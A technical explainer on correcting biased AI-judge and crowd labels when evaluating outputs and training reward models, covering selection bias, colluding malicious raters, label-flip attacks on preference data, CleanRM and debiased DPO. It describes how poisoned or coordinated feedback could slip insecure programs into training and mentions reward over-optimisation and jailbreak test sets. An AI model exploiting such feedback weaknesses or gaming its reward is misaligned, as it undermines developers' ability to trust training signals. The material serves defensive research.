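The easiest check, which requires no new labels, is to compare the judge's pass rate in the trusted sample with its pass rate on all the outputs. In the easy-and-hard example, the rates are 86% in the trusted sample and 80% overall, a gap of nearly three standard errors. Song and colleagues recommend similar comparisons for every recorded characteristic. They also warn that even when these match well, whether a case is labelled may still depend on the unseen truth.

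It is also useful to compare the judge's error on hard and easy tasks. With only 30 labels from hard tasks, the 16-point difference falls just short of statistical significance, but this does not show that the judge's error is the same in both groups. Because the hard-task sample is so small, the developer should also report the effective sample size and the largest weights.

For selection that no record explains, the developer can assume a limit on its strength and see how far the answer moves. Suppose that, among outputs with the same grade from the judge, a bad output may be up to k times as likely as a good one to get a label, or up to k times less likely. In the original sample of 300, experts accepted 200 of the 240 outputs the judge passed and 10 of the 60 it failed. Multiplying and dividing the odds of a good output by k in each group gives these ranges:

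| Assumed limit k | Range for the pass rate |
|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden selection) | 70% |
| 1.25 | 67–73% |
| 2 | 59–78% |

These ranges do not include sampling error. Even at k = 2 they are much narrower than the worst-case bounds, but they depend on k, which can't be estimated from the data. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) criticizes some of these analyses for choosing such limits ad hoc, which can make the bounds too loose to be useful. Recorded characteristics give a rough idea of which limits are plausible. In the dementia study, 4% of participants aged 74 or under at their last visit had an autopsy, compared with 27% of those over 89, so a limit of 1.25 on the effect of unrecorded characteristics would be optimistic.

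Chen and colleagues offer a similar analysis for their own condition. It limits how much the odds that an item is labeled can depend on the AI's estimate, among items with the same true rating. Relaxing this limit widens the bounds.

Reliably detecting the remaining 6.4-point bias with a new random sample would take about 300 labels, enough to replace the original ones. But if the developer knows that hard tasks are underrepresented, 50 more labels from those tasks would reduce the weighted estimate's margin from 8.3 points to about 5.3.

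## Crowd ratings in which most raters may be malicious

The corrections so far treat the cheap labels as if they came from one source whose errors follow a stable pattern. A crowd of raters may include people who want particular items to score well, such as firms that post fake reviews or students who agree to inflate each other's grades. They can coordinate and adapt their ratings to exploit whatever method will process them. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, study the worst case. An unknown share α of the raters is reliable, possibly much less than half. The rest may do anything, including collude with full knowledge of how the reliable raters behave. The trusted labels come from a manager who can personally check a few items.

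### Two groups that contradict each other

Suppose 100 raters judge six outputs, and only the 40 in the first row are reliable:

| Raters | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| 40 | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| 20 | random | random | random | random | random | random |

Each output gets about 50 passes, so a majority vote is useless. Comparing the raters reveals two groups of 40 but doesn't show which one is honest. If the manager checks output A and finds that it is good, the first group must be reliable, and its ratings show which of the other five outputs are good.

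Steinhardt and colleagues use a general version of this example to show why the manager has to rate some items. When fewer than half the raters are reliable, malicious raters can behave exactly like the reliable ones, except with the items shuffled, so no analysis of the ratings alone can tell the two groups apart.

One check is enough here because the groups disagree about every output. If they disagreed about only one output in ten, a manager who checked outputs at random would need 44 checks for a 99% chance of finding a disputed one. Deliberately choosing a disputed output would be quicker, but the paper leaves open whether choosing checks this way helps in general.

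### The guarantee, with numbers

Each item has a quality between 0 and 1, and the manager wants to find the best share β of the N items. Each rater rates about k random items, and the manager rates n. If there are as many raters as items, the theorem says that the manager can, with 99% probability, pick βN items whose average quality is at most ε below that of the best βN, provided that

k is at least of order 1 / (β × α³ × ε⁴), and

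n is at least of order log(1 / (αβε)) / (β × ε²).

Neither formula depends on N, because the manager only has to find out which raters to trust. A random sample of a given size is about as good for this with ten million items as with ten thousand. Without the crowd, the manager would have to rate nearly every item.

The theorem does not state the constants in these formulas. Setting them to 1 gives a rough idea of the scale:

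| Reliable raters (α) | Share to select (β) | Tolerance (ε) | Manager's ratings (n) | Ratings per rater (k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.2 | 150 | 10,000 |
| 20% | 50% | 0.2 | 200 | 156,000 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.2 | 1,400 | 781,000 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.1 | 6,200 | 12.5 million |

When the reliable share falls from a half to a fifth, the manager's work hardly changes, but each rater's work grows about sixteenfold. The bound on the manager's work is close to the best possible, because any method needs at least on the order of 1/(βε²) trusted ratings when α is no larger than β.

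The weak point is the number of ratings each rater must give. A reviewer for NIPS, the conference that published the paper, wrote that it "seems impractical even if all constants are 1/2". Even the first row applies only when there are more than 10,000 items, since a rater can't rate more items than exist, and it assumes as many raters as items. Steinhardt and colleagues suspect that the true requirement is much lower and that something like 1/(αβε²) may be enough, which would be about 100 ratings per rater in the first row.

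The guarantee also covers only average quality. Suppose each output is either good or bad, and a developer selects the better half of 100,000 outputs with a tolerance of 0.2. The 50,000 selected outputs could include 10,000 more bad ones than the best selection would, and the malicious raters may have chosen which ones. That many bad outputs may be acceptable in general training data, but the guarantee would not protect against someone who wants to slip in a few hundred programs with a security hole.

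### How the algorithm works

1. **Collect the ratings.** The algorithm assigns items to raters at random and enters the ratings in a table with a row for each rater and a column for each item. Most cells stay empty.
2. **Fill in each rater's favorites.** For every rater, it estimates which βN items that rater would put at the top. It chooses these sets to match the ratings as closely as possible while keeping the whole table close to *low rank*, meaning that a few patterns of rows can generate all the others.
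3. **Rate some items as the manager.** The manager rates n random items after the crowd has finished.
4. **Choose a row.** The algorithm draws some of the filled-in rows at random and keeps the one that the manager's ratings favor most.
5. **Turn the row into a selection.** The entries in the row may be fractions, so a randomized rounding step converts them into a definite set of items.

The second step is the most important. Two raters who each see a few of a million items will almost never have rated the same one, so the algorithm can't compare them directly. But reliable raters roughly agree on which items are best, so their completed rows should be nearly identical, and a block of identical rows has rank 1. Limiting the rank forces the algorithm to explain many raters with few patterns, which fills in missing ratings and averages out random mistakes. Limiting the rank directly is computationally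 hard, so the algorithm uses a standard substitute and limits the *nuclear norm*, the sum of the table's singular values.

Pooling ratings in this way also lets malicious raters affect the rows of honest ones. The most original part of the proof shows that this influence is small. A further rule limits each row to selecting at most βN items, which blocks a simpler attack. Without this limit, if only 10% of items are good, a spammer who gives top marks to a random half of all items would have more influence than an honest rater who gives top marks to a tenth.

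In the fourth step, the published version by Steinhardt and colleagues draws 2 × log(2/δ) / α rows, where δ is the acceptable chance of failure. If a fifth of the raters are reliable (α = 0.2) and δ = 1%, that is 53 rows, which almost certainly include at least one good row from a reliable rater.

The manager's ratings differ from a *gold set* mainly in timing. A gold set is a set of questions with known answers that employers mix into the work to catch careless raters. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes such questions for people who label language-model data. Malicious raters who recognize a gold question can answer it correctly and lie on the rest. They cannot do this if the manager waits until they have submitted their ratings, then picks items at random to rate.

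Reliable raters need not agree with the manager exactly. The theorem requires that when the manager thinks one item is clearly better than another, the reliable raters' average ratings differ in the same direction, by at least 1/L times as much. If their yes-or-no ratings match the manager's 60% of the time, L is 5. This is 1/J, the factor by which the Rogan–Gladen correction magnifies chance differences. The published error bound also grows with L. It is (2L + 1) × ε when this condition holds exactly, so it rises from 3ε for L = 1 to 11ε for L = 5.

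One reviewer objected that the algorithm also needs to know α in advance, and others asked for a test on real ratings. Community Notes, the fact-checking program on the social network X, already uses a related low-rank model to separate a note's quality from its raters' ideology. The program has no manager, and shows a note only if people on different sides find it helpful. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) points out that the model otherwise gives all raters equal influence, which leaves it open to strategic rating. The paper's new model also estimates how well each rater tracks quality. This made simulated attacks much less effective, and on heavily viewed notes the new model matched the old one's accuracy with 26–40% fewer ratings.

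### A short list of candidate answers

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) extends the idea from ratings to data in general. A share α of the data points comes from the distribution of interest, and the rest are arbitrary. If α is at most a half, no method can guarantee a single correct answer, because the fake data may contain a shifted copy of the real data. A method can still return a short list that contains at least one good answer, an approach called *list-decodable learning*. In the *semi-verified model*, the learner also has a few trusted points from the distribution of interest and uses them to choose from the list.

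The list can be short because fake data that resembles the real data can shift the answer only a little, and fake data that looks different forms a separate cluster. Only a cluster with at least a share α of the points could be the real one, and there can be at most 1/α such clusters without overlap, or five when α is 20%. Choosing among m candidates takes on the order of log(m) trusted points, since one point can rule out half of the remaining candidates.

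How much this helps depends on how complicated the answer is. Suppose each data point consists of 1,000 unrelated measurements, each with standard deviation σ, and we want to estimate all 1,000 averages. One trusted point is typically about 32σ away from the true averages. With α = 20%, the list contains a candidate within about 3.4σ of them, again ignoring constants. It would take almost 90 trusted points to get that close without the list, but choosing from a list of about five should take only a handful if the candidates are far apart.

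The same guarantee is useless for a single number. A pass rate of 70% has σ = 0.46, so an error of 3.4σ would be larger than the whole range from 0 to 1. The difference estimator is still better for measuring a pass rate.

The result is also too weak for reward models. Training one on comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula is a form of logistic regression, and Charikar and colleagues call their bound for linear classification with logistic loss "essentially vacuous". It allows an excess loss of order 1/√α, or about 2.2 when α is 20%, but a model that gives every output the same score has a loss of only 0.69. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) makes some progress on classification. It proves that one can learn threshold functions, a simple kind of classifier, even if most crowd workers are malicious, as long as the others are right more often than not on each item.

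The final answer can be no more accurate than the best candidate on the list. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that earlier methods produced inaccurate lists and studies when more accurate ones are possible.

### How few reliable raters are enough

*A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017) shows that the share of reliable raters can be extremely small if there are enough raters in total. If each reliable rater judges 10 random items without error, any share above 1 in 1,024 is sufficient.

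The threshold of 1 in 1,024 comes from the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to answer yes or no on ten items. If more than 1 in 1,024 raters are reliable, the correct pattern always gets more than an even share of the answers, so at least one wrong pattern gets less than an even share and can be ruled out. Ruling out patterns for every set of ten items leaves a limited number of clearly different solutions, and the trusted labels are used to choose among them. At exactly 1 in 1,024, the malicious raters can make all the patterns equally common, which leaves no information in the ratings. If reliable raters are wrong 10% of the time, the threshold rises to about 1 in 357.

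The method needs more than N¹⁰ raters for N items, or more than 10²⁰ raters for 100 items. It therefore shows what is possible in principle but is not a practical way to collect feedback.

### Feedback on language models

Most defenses for language-model training assume that malicious feedback is limited. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes earlier work in which an attacker can change only a certain fraction of the comparisons. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) also limits the attacker to flipping a fixed number of labels.

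Work on panels of AI judges also relies on corrupted judges being in the minority. Panels usually average their judges' scores, so one judge that returns zero for everything pulls down the result. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *RoPoLL*, replace the average with the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' scores. They corrupted 30% of the scores by setting each criterion at random to its lowest or highest value. Three small judges combined with the geometric median then had lower error than a single judge with 18 times as many parameters. But Acharya and colleagues note that if most judges are corrupted, the true score cannot be identified without further information, which trusted labels could provide.

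*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, 2026) presents a method that learns how far to trust each rater and reverses the answers of those who are consistently wrong. It was tested on simulated robot control. Such a method faces the same ambiguity as the two groups of 40 if it has only the raters' comparisons, because reversing both the reward and every rater's trust value fits the data equally well. One trusted comparison could show which version is correct.

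For reward models, the closest counterpart to the semi-verified model addresses differing preferences instead of malice. In *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024) train 100 small scoring heads on top of one model. The heads all fit the training comparisons but differ on new ones, so they serve as a list of candidates. A few trusted comparisons then set each head's weight, which is divided by about 2.7 for every mistake the head makes.

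These results are for a 2-billion-parameter model on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. The trusted comparisons are counted separately for each type of data.

| Reward model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 88.4% |
| 100 heads, equal weights | 87.1% |
| Reweighted with 1 trusted comparison | 86.5% |
| Reweighted with 5 | 88.5% |
| Reweighted with 10 | 89.7% |
| Best weights, chosen using the test answers | 93.1% |

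Ten comparisons are far too few to train a reward model, so even a small gain is notable. But reweighting the heads works only if some combination of them is already close to what the user wants. On comparisons about harmlessness, reweighting raised accuracy from 50.9% to 57.7%, while a model fine-tuned on that kind of data reached 73.3%.

AI judges fit the assumptions of the 2016 theorem poorly. It requires many reliable raters whose mistakes are independent, but developers have perhaps a dozen strong judges, and the judges' mistakes are correlated. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) attributes this correlation to overlapping training data, shared architectures and reused prompts. But an AI judge can grade every output, so there are no missing ratings to fill in. Developers can compare each judge with the expert labels directly and need only the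 last part of the method, choosing a candidate.

Choosing a judge also works only if at least one is reliable on most of the outputs. If one judge is good at mathematics and another at security, the developer has to choose separately for each subject, with separate expert labels. If every judge passes the same insecure programs, choosing among them can't correct the error, though expert labels on a random sample could at least reveal that even the best judge is often wrong.

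## Training a reward model when five per cent of its labels are clean

Subtracting a judge's average error corrects a pass rate but doesn't improve a reward model. If every output's score falls by the same amount, the ranking stays the same and the policy learns to write the same outputs. A correction for training has to change what the reward model learns from each label.

### Gold Loss Correction

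Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, proposed *Gold Loss Correction*, which estimates one table of flip probabilities from trusted labels and applies it to all the cheap ones. With pass-or-fail labels it works as follows:

1. A first model trains on the cheap labels and learns to predict the cheap label of any output.
2. The developer runs this model on the trusted outputs and averages its predictions separately for good and bad ones. Suppose it predicts a pass with an average probability of 0.9 for good outputs and 0.3 for bad ones. The estimated flip rates are then 0.1 from good to bad and 0.3 from bad to good.
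3. A second model learns to predict p, the probability that an output is really good. Before comparing p with a cheap label, the training program converts it into the probability of a pass, 0.9p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.6p. For trusted outputs, it compares p with the trusted label directly.

Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016) call this conversion *forward correction* in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*. It applies the Rogan–Gladen equation to single outputs, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%.

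Hendrycks and colleagues tested the method on data whose labels they had deliberately corrupted. The table gives test errors in per cent when 5% of the labels were trusted. For the IMDB film reviews, each figure is roughly the average over corruption levels from 0 to 100%.

| Data and corruption | Trusted labels only | All labels, uncorrected | Gold Loss Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, some labels replaced at random | 36.9 | 26.7 | 25.0 |
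| Film reviews, some labels reversed | 36.9 | 49.2 | 25.2 |
| Small images, labelled by a weak classifier | 39.6 | 27.1 | 21.9 |

The gain is largest for reversed labels because most of them are wrong at high corruption levels, and the model can use the table to undo the reversal. The weak classifier, which labelled only 40% of the images correctly, is the closest of the three to an AI judge. With its labels, the method's advantage over no correction shrank from 5.2 points to 1.4 when only 1% of the labels were trusted.

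A single table fails when the noise varies from item to item. Suppose the judge wrongly passes 50% of bad long answers but only 10% of bad short ones, and the two kinds are equally common. The average is 30%, so the table is the same as in the example. For bad long answers, the table converts the judge's 0.5 pass rate into (0.5 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 0.33. The reward model will therefore give these answers a one-in-three chance of being good, and training will still reward the policy for writing them.

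More generally, as long as the two rates sum to less than one, the table applies the same increasing function to every prediction. With plenty of data, the correction can therefore make the scores more accurate, but it cannot change their order. For example, if the judge also fails 60% of very short good answers, these rank below bad long answers both before the correction (0.4 against 0.5) and after it (0.17 against 0.33).

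### Deriving the corrected loss

*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates two noise rates for each output: μ, the probability that it gets a fail if it is good, and ν, the probability that it gets a pass if it is bad. The method uses these rates to correct the *loss*, the penalty on each prediction, which training tries to minimize.

Let ℓ₁ be the loss for an output whose true label is good (the positive loss) and ℓ₀ the loss for one whose true label is bad (the negative loss). The developer sees only passes and fails, and needs a corrected loss for each, L₁ and L₀, that gives the right loss on average. A good output gets a pass with probability 1 − μ and a bad one with probability ν, so the requirement is

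(1 − μ) × L₁ + μ × L₀ = ℓ₁

ν × L₁ + (1 − ν) × L₀ = ℓ₀.

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − ν and the second by μ, then subtracting, eliminates L₀. The other unknown follows in the same way:

L₁ = ((1 − ν) × ℓ₁ − μ × ℓ₀) / (1 − μ − ν)

L₀ = ((1 − μ) × ℓ₀ − ν × ℓ₁) / (1 − μ − ν).

With μ = 0.1 and ν = 0.3 the denominator is 0.6. A pass then counts as 1.167ℓ₁ − 0.167ℓ₀ and a fail as 1.5ℓ₀ − 0.5ℓ₁. To check this for good outputs, 90% of which pass:

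0.9 × (1.167ℓ₁ − 0.167ℓ₀) + 0.1 × (1.5ℓ₀ − 0.5ℓ₁) = ℓ₁.

For bad outputs, 30% of which pass:

0.3 × (1.167ℓ₁ − 0.167ℓ₀) + 0.7 × (1.5ℓ₀ − 0.5ℓ₁) = ℓ₀.

Wrongly passed bad outputs add 0.35ℓ₁ to the average loss. The negative weights correct for this by making the correctly failed bad outputs subtract the same amount.

*Learning with Noisy Labels*, by Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, derives the formula for rates that depend only on the true label and sum to less than one. The denominator, 1 − μ − ν, is Youden's J, so the formula breaks down when J is zero, as the Rogan–Gladen correction does. If the rates sum to more than one, a pass is evidence that the output is bad, and the developer should reverse the labels first. The part of the paper's error bound that comes from limited data is proportional to 1 / J, so when J halves, the developer typically needs about four times as many labels to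 compensate.

### Losses that fall without limit

A negative weight on a loss rewards the model for making that loss larger. The usual loss for yes-or-no labels, *cross-entropy*, is −log(p) for a good output and −log(1 − p) for a bad one, where p is the model's probability that the output is good. The second grows without limit as p approaches 1. For an output labelled as a pass, the corrected loss in the example is −0.26 when p is 90%, −0.76 when p is 99% and −1.15 when p is 99.9%. After that, each additional 9 in p lowers the loss by about 0.38.

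If each output had many cheap labels, the occasional fail would raise the loss too much for such extreme predictions to be worthwhile. But most outputs in a training set have only one label, so a large network can push p toward 1 for every output that passed and toward 0 for every output that failed, and the total loss then falls without limit. The network has then memorized the cheap labels, including their mistakes, which the correction was meant to prevent.

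*Lower-Bounded Proper Losses for Weakly Supervised Classification* (Yoshida, Takenouchi and Sugiyama, 2021) shows how much accuracy can suffer when a corrected loss has no lower bound. The researchers trained image classifiers on labels that each named a class the image did not belong to, an extreme form of noise. With ten classes, a network trained with the corrected loss reached 28.9% accuracy. Adding a penalty on the square of the network's raw outputs, which grows faster than the corrected loss can fall, raised accuracy to 49.7%. For a simple linear model on an easier task, the penalty raised accuracy only from 81.5% to 83.8%.

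Forward correction does not have this problem. In the example, the predicted probability of a pass is at most 0.9, so the loss for a pass is at least −log(0.9) = 0.105. Patrini and colleagues usually got better results with it than with the corrected loss derived above, which they call *backward correction*. In one test with a known table, where 60% of the labels in several image classes were wrong, forward correction reached 87.6% accuracy and backward correction reached 74.3%. A network can still memorize mistakes under forward correction. *Label Noise* (2023) points out that noise sets a minimum for the average loss of even a perfect model. For outputs that are certainly good and pass 90% of the time, this minimum is 0.325. Keeping the training loss from falling below such a bound improved performance.

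Squared error avoids the problem in another way. With this loss, the correction amounts to replacing each cheap label r (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) with a *recovered label*,

(r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν),

and training on that. In the example a pass becomes 1.167 and a fail −0.5. Good outputs then average 0.9 × 1.167 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1 and bad ones average 0, as they should. The loss cannot fall without limit because it is smallest when the model's score equals the recovered label. Pan and colleagues allow either loss. They also stop training when the loss on held-out data stops improving, which limits memorization.

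### Estimating each output's noise rates

CleanRM trains a second network to estimate the rates μ and ν for every output. In this design, the judge has not labelled the trusted outputs, so the network cannot count the judge's mistakes. Instead, it learns rates that make the recovered labels resemble the trusted ones on similar outputs.

The comparison uses *optimal transport*, a method for turning one distribution into another with the least total change. Each output with a cheap label must be paired with one or more trusted outputs, and every trusted output must receive an equal share. The mismatch in a pairing is the difference between the recovered and trusted labels plus the distance between the two outputs in a language model's internal representation. The algorithm finds the pairings with the lowest total mismatch, changes the estimated rates to reduce that total, and repeats. Comparing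 labels alone would only correct the overall share of good outputs. The distance term makes the algorithm more likely to match an answer about medicine with trusted answers about medicine.

Pan and colleagues rescale both terms of the loss to run from 0 to 1 in each batch. This matters because a recovered label is always at least 1 for a pass and at most 0 for a fail, so higher estimated noise rates move it further from the trusted labels. With an ordinary squared difference and no rescaling, the loss would always be lowest when the estimated noise rates were zero.

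Suppose the judge passes 70% of the outputs of some kind, but only 40% of similar trusted outputs are good. The estimated error rates should then bring the average recovered label down to 0.4. Rates of μ = 0 and ν = 0.5 give (0.7 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.4, but μ = 0.1 and ν = 0.57 also give about 0.4, and we cannot tell from the data which pair is right. This does not bias the training, because the expected corrected loss depends only on the average recovered label. Pan and colleagues also prove that the method finds both true rates, but their proof in effect assumes that it matches good and bad outputs correctly within every small neighborhood.

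A more basic difficulty is that, to get the 40% right, the method has to learn from the trusted labels how often each kind of output is good, which is what the reward model itself is supposed to learn. If the noise rates could vary arbitrarily from one output to the next, the untrusted labels would add nothing to the trusted ones. The untrusted labels help only when the judge's mistakes follow a simpler pattern than quality does, such as leniency toward long answers.

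### Results on three datasets

Pan and colleagues used ratings of single answers from three public datasets: helpfulness in HelpSteer, overall quality in UltraFeedback and severity of harm in PKU-SafeRLHF. They converted each rating to a yes-or-no label and treated it as the truth, although UltraFeedback's ratings come from GPT-4. They kept 5% of the training labels as trusted, or about 1,850 for HelpSteer, and flipped some of the rest. The chance of a flip varied by answer, depending on the predictions of a reward model trained on the clean data.

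The main measure is R², the share of the variation in the clean test labels that the reward model's scores explain. It is negative when the scores are worse than giving every answer the average. CleanRM had the highest R² on all three datasets, ahead of 20 other denoising methods. These are some of the results:

| Method | Uses trusted labels | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
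| No correction | No | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Forward correction | No | −0.100 | 0.403 | 0.684 |
| Gold Loss Correction | Yes | 0.076 | 0.422 | 0.702 |
| SelectiveRM | No | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| TrainRef (best rival) | Yes | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | Yes | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

HelpSteer shows the largest differences partly because its labels are uneven. The reported errors imply that about nine in ten test answers have the same label, so even a modest flip rate among those produces more wrong labels than there are answers in the remaining tenth.

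Trusted labels alone do not explain the ranking. SelectiveRM, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, uses no trusted labels and comes within 0.012 of TrainRef on every dataset. Gold Loss Correction does use them, but performs much worse than either method. CleanRM's lead depends on the measure. On HelpSteer, its average absolute error is 0.163, while the lowest of any method is 0.076.

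To see which part of CleanRM matters, Pan and colleagues replaced each part in turn:

| Version | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| One noise rate for all answers, corrected loss | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Separate rates for each answer, forward correction | 0.232 | 0.444 | 0.735 |
| Separate rates for each answer, corrected loss | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Estimating separate rates matters most, but the first version is a weak comparison because it assumes both that all answers have the same noise and that μ equals ν. The second version's result contradicts Patrini and colleagues' finding that forward correction usually works better. Pan and colleagues attribute the difference to forward correction being right only in the limit of infinite data.

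The number of trusted labels made little difference. On UltraFeedback, the improvement levelled off at about 60% of the trusted labels, or 3% of the training data. With a fifth of the trusted labels and a noise rate of 20%, R² was still above 0.47.

Better reward models also produced safer policies. Pan and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models for 20 steps against reward models from PKU-SafeRLHF, then tested them on three collections of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. The scores are the shares of responses that an AI judge, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, called safe:

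| Policy and reward model | HarmBench | FFT | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no correction | 0.665 | 0.287 | 0.595 |
| Qwen3-8B, TrainRef | 0.749 | 0.443 | 0.678 |
| Qwen3-8B, CleanRM | 0.794 | 0.515 | 0.750 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no correction | 0.522 | 0.399 | 0.463 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TrainRef | 0.667 | 0.559 | 0.540 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CleanRM | 0.696 | 0.582 | 0.575 |

These gains are large, but under the judge's instructions, any refusal counts as safe, so a policy that refused everything would get a perfect score. The tests do not measure whether the policies remained helpful. Pan and colleagues chose 20 steps to avoid over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls, so the results do not show whether the correction would persist with longer training.

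### How far the results carry over

The simulated noise suits the method because a reward model's predictions determine the flip rates, so a similar network should be able to learn them. Real raters' mistakes may be less regular. The trusted labels are also a random sample of the training data. Optimal transport relies on this because the method makes the recovered labels match the trusted ones. If experts had graded mostly easy tasks, as in the earlier example, the method would match hard outputs to easy ones and carry over the wrong share of good outputs.

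CleanRM also requires ratings of single answers, such as likes, whereas most reward models are trained on comparisons between answers. Pan and colleagues leave comparisons to future work. Another approach uses trusted pairs to estimate the average error in the preference loss, then corrects for it.

The paper's most important omission, including in its appendix, is a reward model trained on the trusted labels alone. Without this baseline, readers cannot tell how much the other 95% of the labels contributed. The baseline might do well, because every method in the main comparison adds a small network to an existing reward model, and 1,850 labels may be enough to train that network. Removing trusted labels had only a weak effect, which suggests that the other labels do help, but this is weaker evidence than a direct comparison would be.

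Patrini and colleagues made that comparison on Clothing1M, a collection of a million clothing images with real labelling errors and 50,000 additional images with clean labels, a ratio close to CleanRM's. The same kind of network reached these accuracies:

| Training labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 million noisy labels, uncorrected | 68.9% |
| 1 million noisy labels, forward correction | 69.8% |
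| 50,000 clean labels | 75.2% |
| 1 million noisy labels with forward correction, then 50,000 clean labels | 80.4% |

The correction added less than one point, and training on the clean labels alone scored more than five points higher than training on a million corrected ones. The noisy labels were still valuable as a first stage of training. Patrini and colleagues did not try that first stage without the correction, so the correction may have contributed little to the final 80.4%. A developer with a few thousand trusted labels should at least try training on the noisy labels and then the trusted ones before using anything more complicated.

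### Finding the biased labels one at a time

Trusted labels can also show which ordinary labels to recheck. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) train a reward model on ordinary comparisons and then estimate each comparison's *influence*, which is how much the model's loss on a small trusted set would change if that comparison counted slightly more in training. If the loss would rise, the model is probably learning something wrong from that comparison.

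The influence of a training comparison d is

−(gradient of the trusted loss) × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the loss on d),

where a gradient describes how a loss changes with each of the model's parameters, and H describes the curvature of the training loss. Computing the inverse of H exactly is infeasible for a language model, so Min and colleagues approximate it. They also compress each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. Processing 100,000 comparisons then takes about 11 hours. The method works directly on comparisons and needs no model of the noise.

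Min and colleagues tested the influence-based method on 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They flipped 6.6% of the labels to favor longer answers and, in a separate test, 4.2% to favor sycophantic ones. They then measured how often a randomly chosen flipped comparison had a more harmful influence than an unflipped one, where guessing would give 50%. The method scored 80% for length and 71% for sycophancy, compared with about 60% for methods based on the model's uncertainty or on distance from the trusted examples.

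They then looked for mistakes in the original human labels and asked people to review 100 comparisons that the method had flagged and 100 chosen at random:

| | Label wrong | Label right | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most harmful by influence | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 at random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

Automatically reversing all the flagged labels would have corrected 47 mistakes and introduced 38 new ones, a net reduction of only nine. But an expert who rechecks flagged comparisons finds 3.6 times as many mistakes per check as one who rechecks comparisons at random.

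In a simulation, Min and colleagues also used influence to improve a rater's judgement. A simulated expert labelled 432 pairs of answers. A non-expert labelled 8,218 pairs but gave the wrong weight to qualities such as correctness and verbosity. Adjusting the non-expert's weights to fit the comparisons with helpful influence raised agreement with the expert by 15.8 points. The simulation assumed that both raters gave every answer the same score on each quality and disagreed only about the weights, which is simpler than real disagreement.

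Both applications still worked with about 50 trusted comparisons, but the choice of comparisons mattered. The detection rate for length bias fell from 80% to 62% when the trusted set came from a different dataset. The best set for detecting length bias contained only pairs in which the better answer was short. CleanRM needs trusted labels that represent the training data, while this method works best with labels chosen to contradict a particular bias. The developer therefore has to suspect the bias beforehand. Sets chosen this way are unsuitable for training the reward model, because a model trained on the length-bias set, for example, would learn to prefer short answers.

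## Training on the preferences of a biased AI judge

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea behind the difference estimator to the training loss for *preference pairs*, which CleanRM does not handle. Each pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label for the better one. An AI judge labels N pairs, and a validation sample of n pairs shows how the judge's mistakes change the loss.

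### Direct preference optimisation

The correction builds on *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The aim is the usual one in RLHF: a high expected reward, minus β times a penalty for drifting away from a fixed *reference policy*, which is normally the model as it was before this stage of training. This problem has a known solution. The best policy takes the reference policy's probability for each response, multiplies it by exp(reward / β) and rescales the results to add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

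reward = β × log(π / π_ref) + a term that depends only on the prompt,

where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy assign to the response.

In the Bradley–Terry model, only differences between rewards matter, so the last term cancels. The *margin* t is the first response's reward minus the second's. Under the model, people prefer the first response with probability σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ). DPO adjusts the policy to minimize −log σ(t) when the label favors the first response and −log σ(−t) when it favors the second. If the labels come from a biased judge, DPO fits the judge's preferences.

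### The corrected loss

Debiased DPO, or DB-DPO, instead minimizes

(average loss with the judge's labels over the N pairs) − (average of w × (loss with the judge's label − loss with the trusted label) over the n pairs).

The weight w is a density ratio. It matters when the trusted labels come from an existing dataset, in which other models or people wrote the responses. If w is correct, the corrected loss has the same expected value as the loss with trusted labels on all N pairs, however biased the judge is.

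This correction changes what the policy learns, whereas subtracting a constant from every score would not. The two losses in the second average are equal when the labels agree and differ by t, up to sign, when they disagree, because log σ(t) − log σ(−t) = t. If the judge picked the first response but the trusted label favors the second, the correction adds w × t to the loss, so training lowers the margin. In the opposite case, training raises the margin.

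Suppose a judge prefers the longer of two similar answers 80% of the time, while people prefer it 50% of the time. Let t be the margin in favor of the longer answer. The average loss with the judge's labels is

−0.8 × log σ(t) − 0.2 × log σ(−t).

The slope of the loss is σ(t) − 0.8, so the minimum is at σ(t) = 0.8, or t = 1.39, where the policy has learned the judge's preference exactly. With β = 0.1, reaching that minimum would multiply the odds of writing the longer answer instead of the shorter one by exp(13.9), or about a million.

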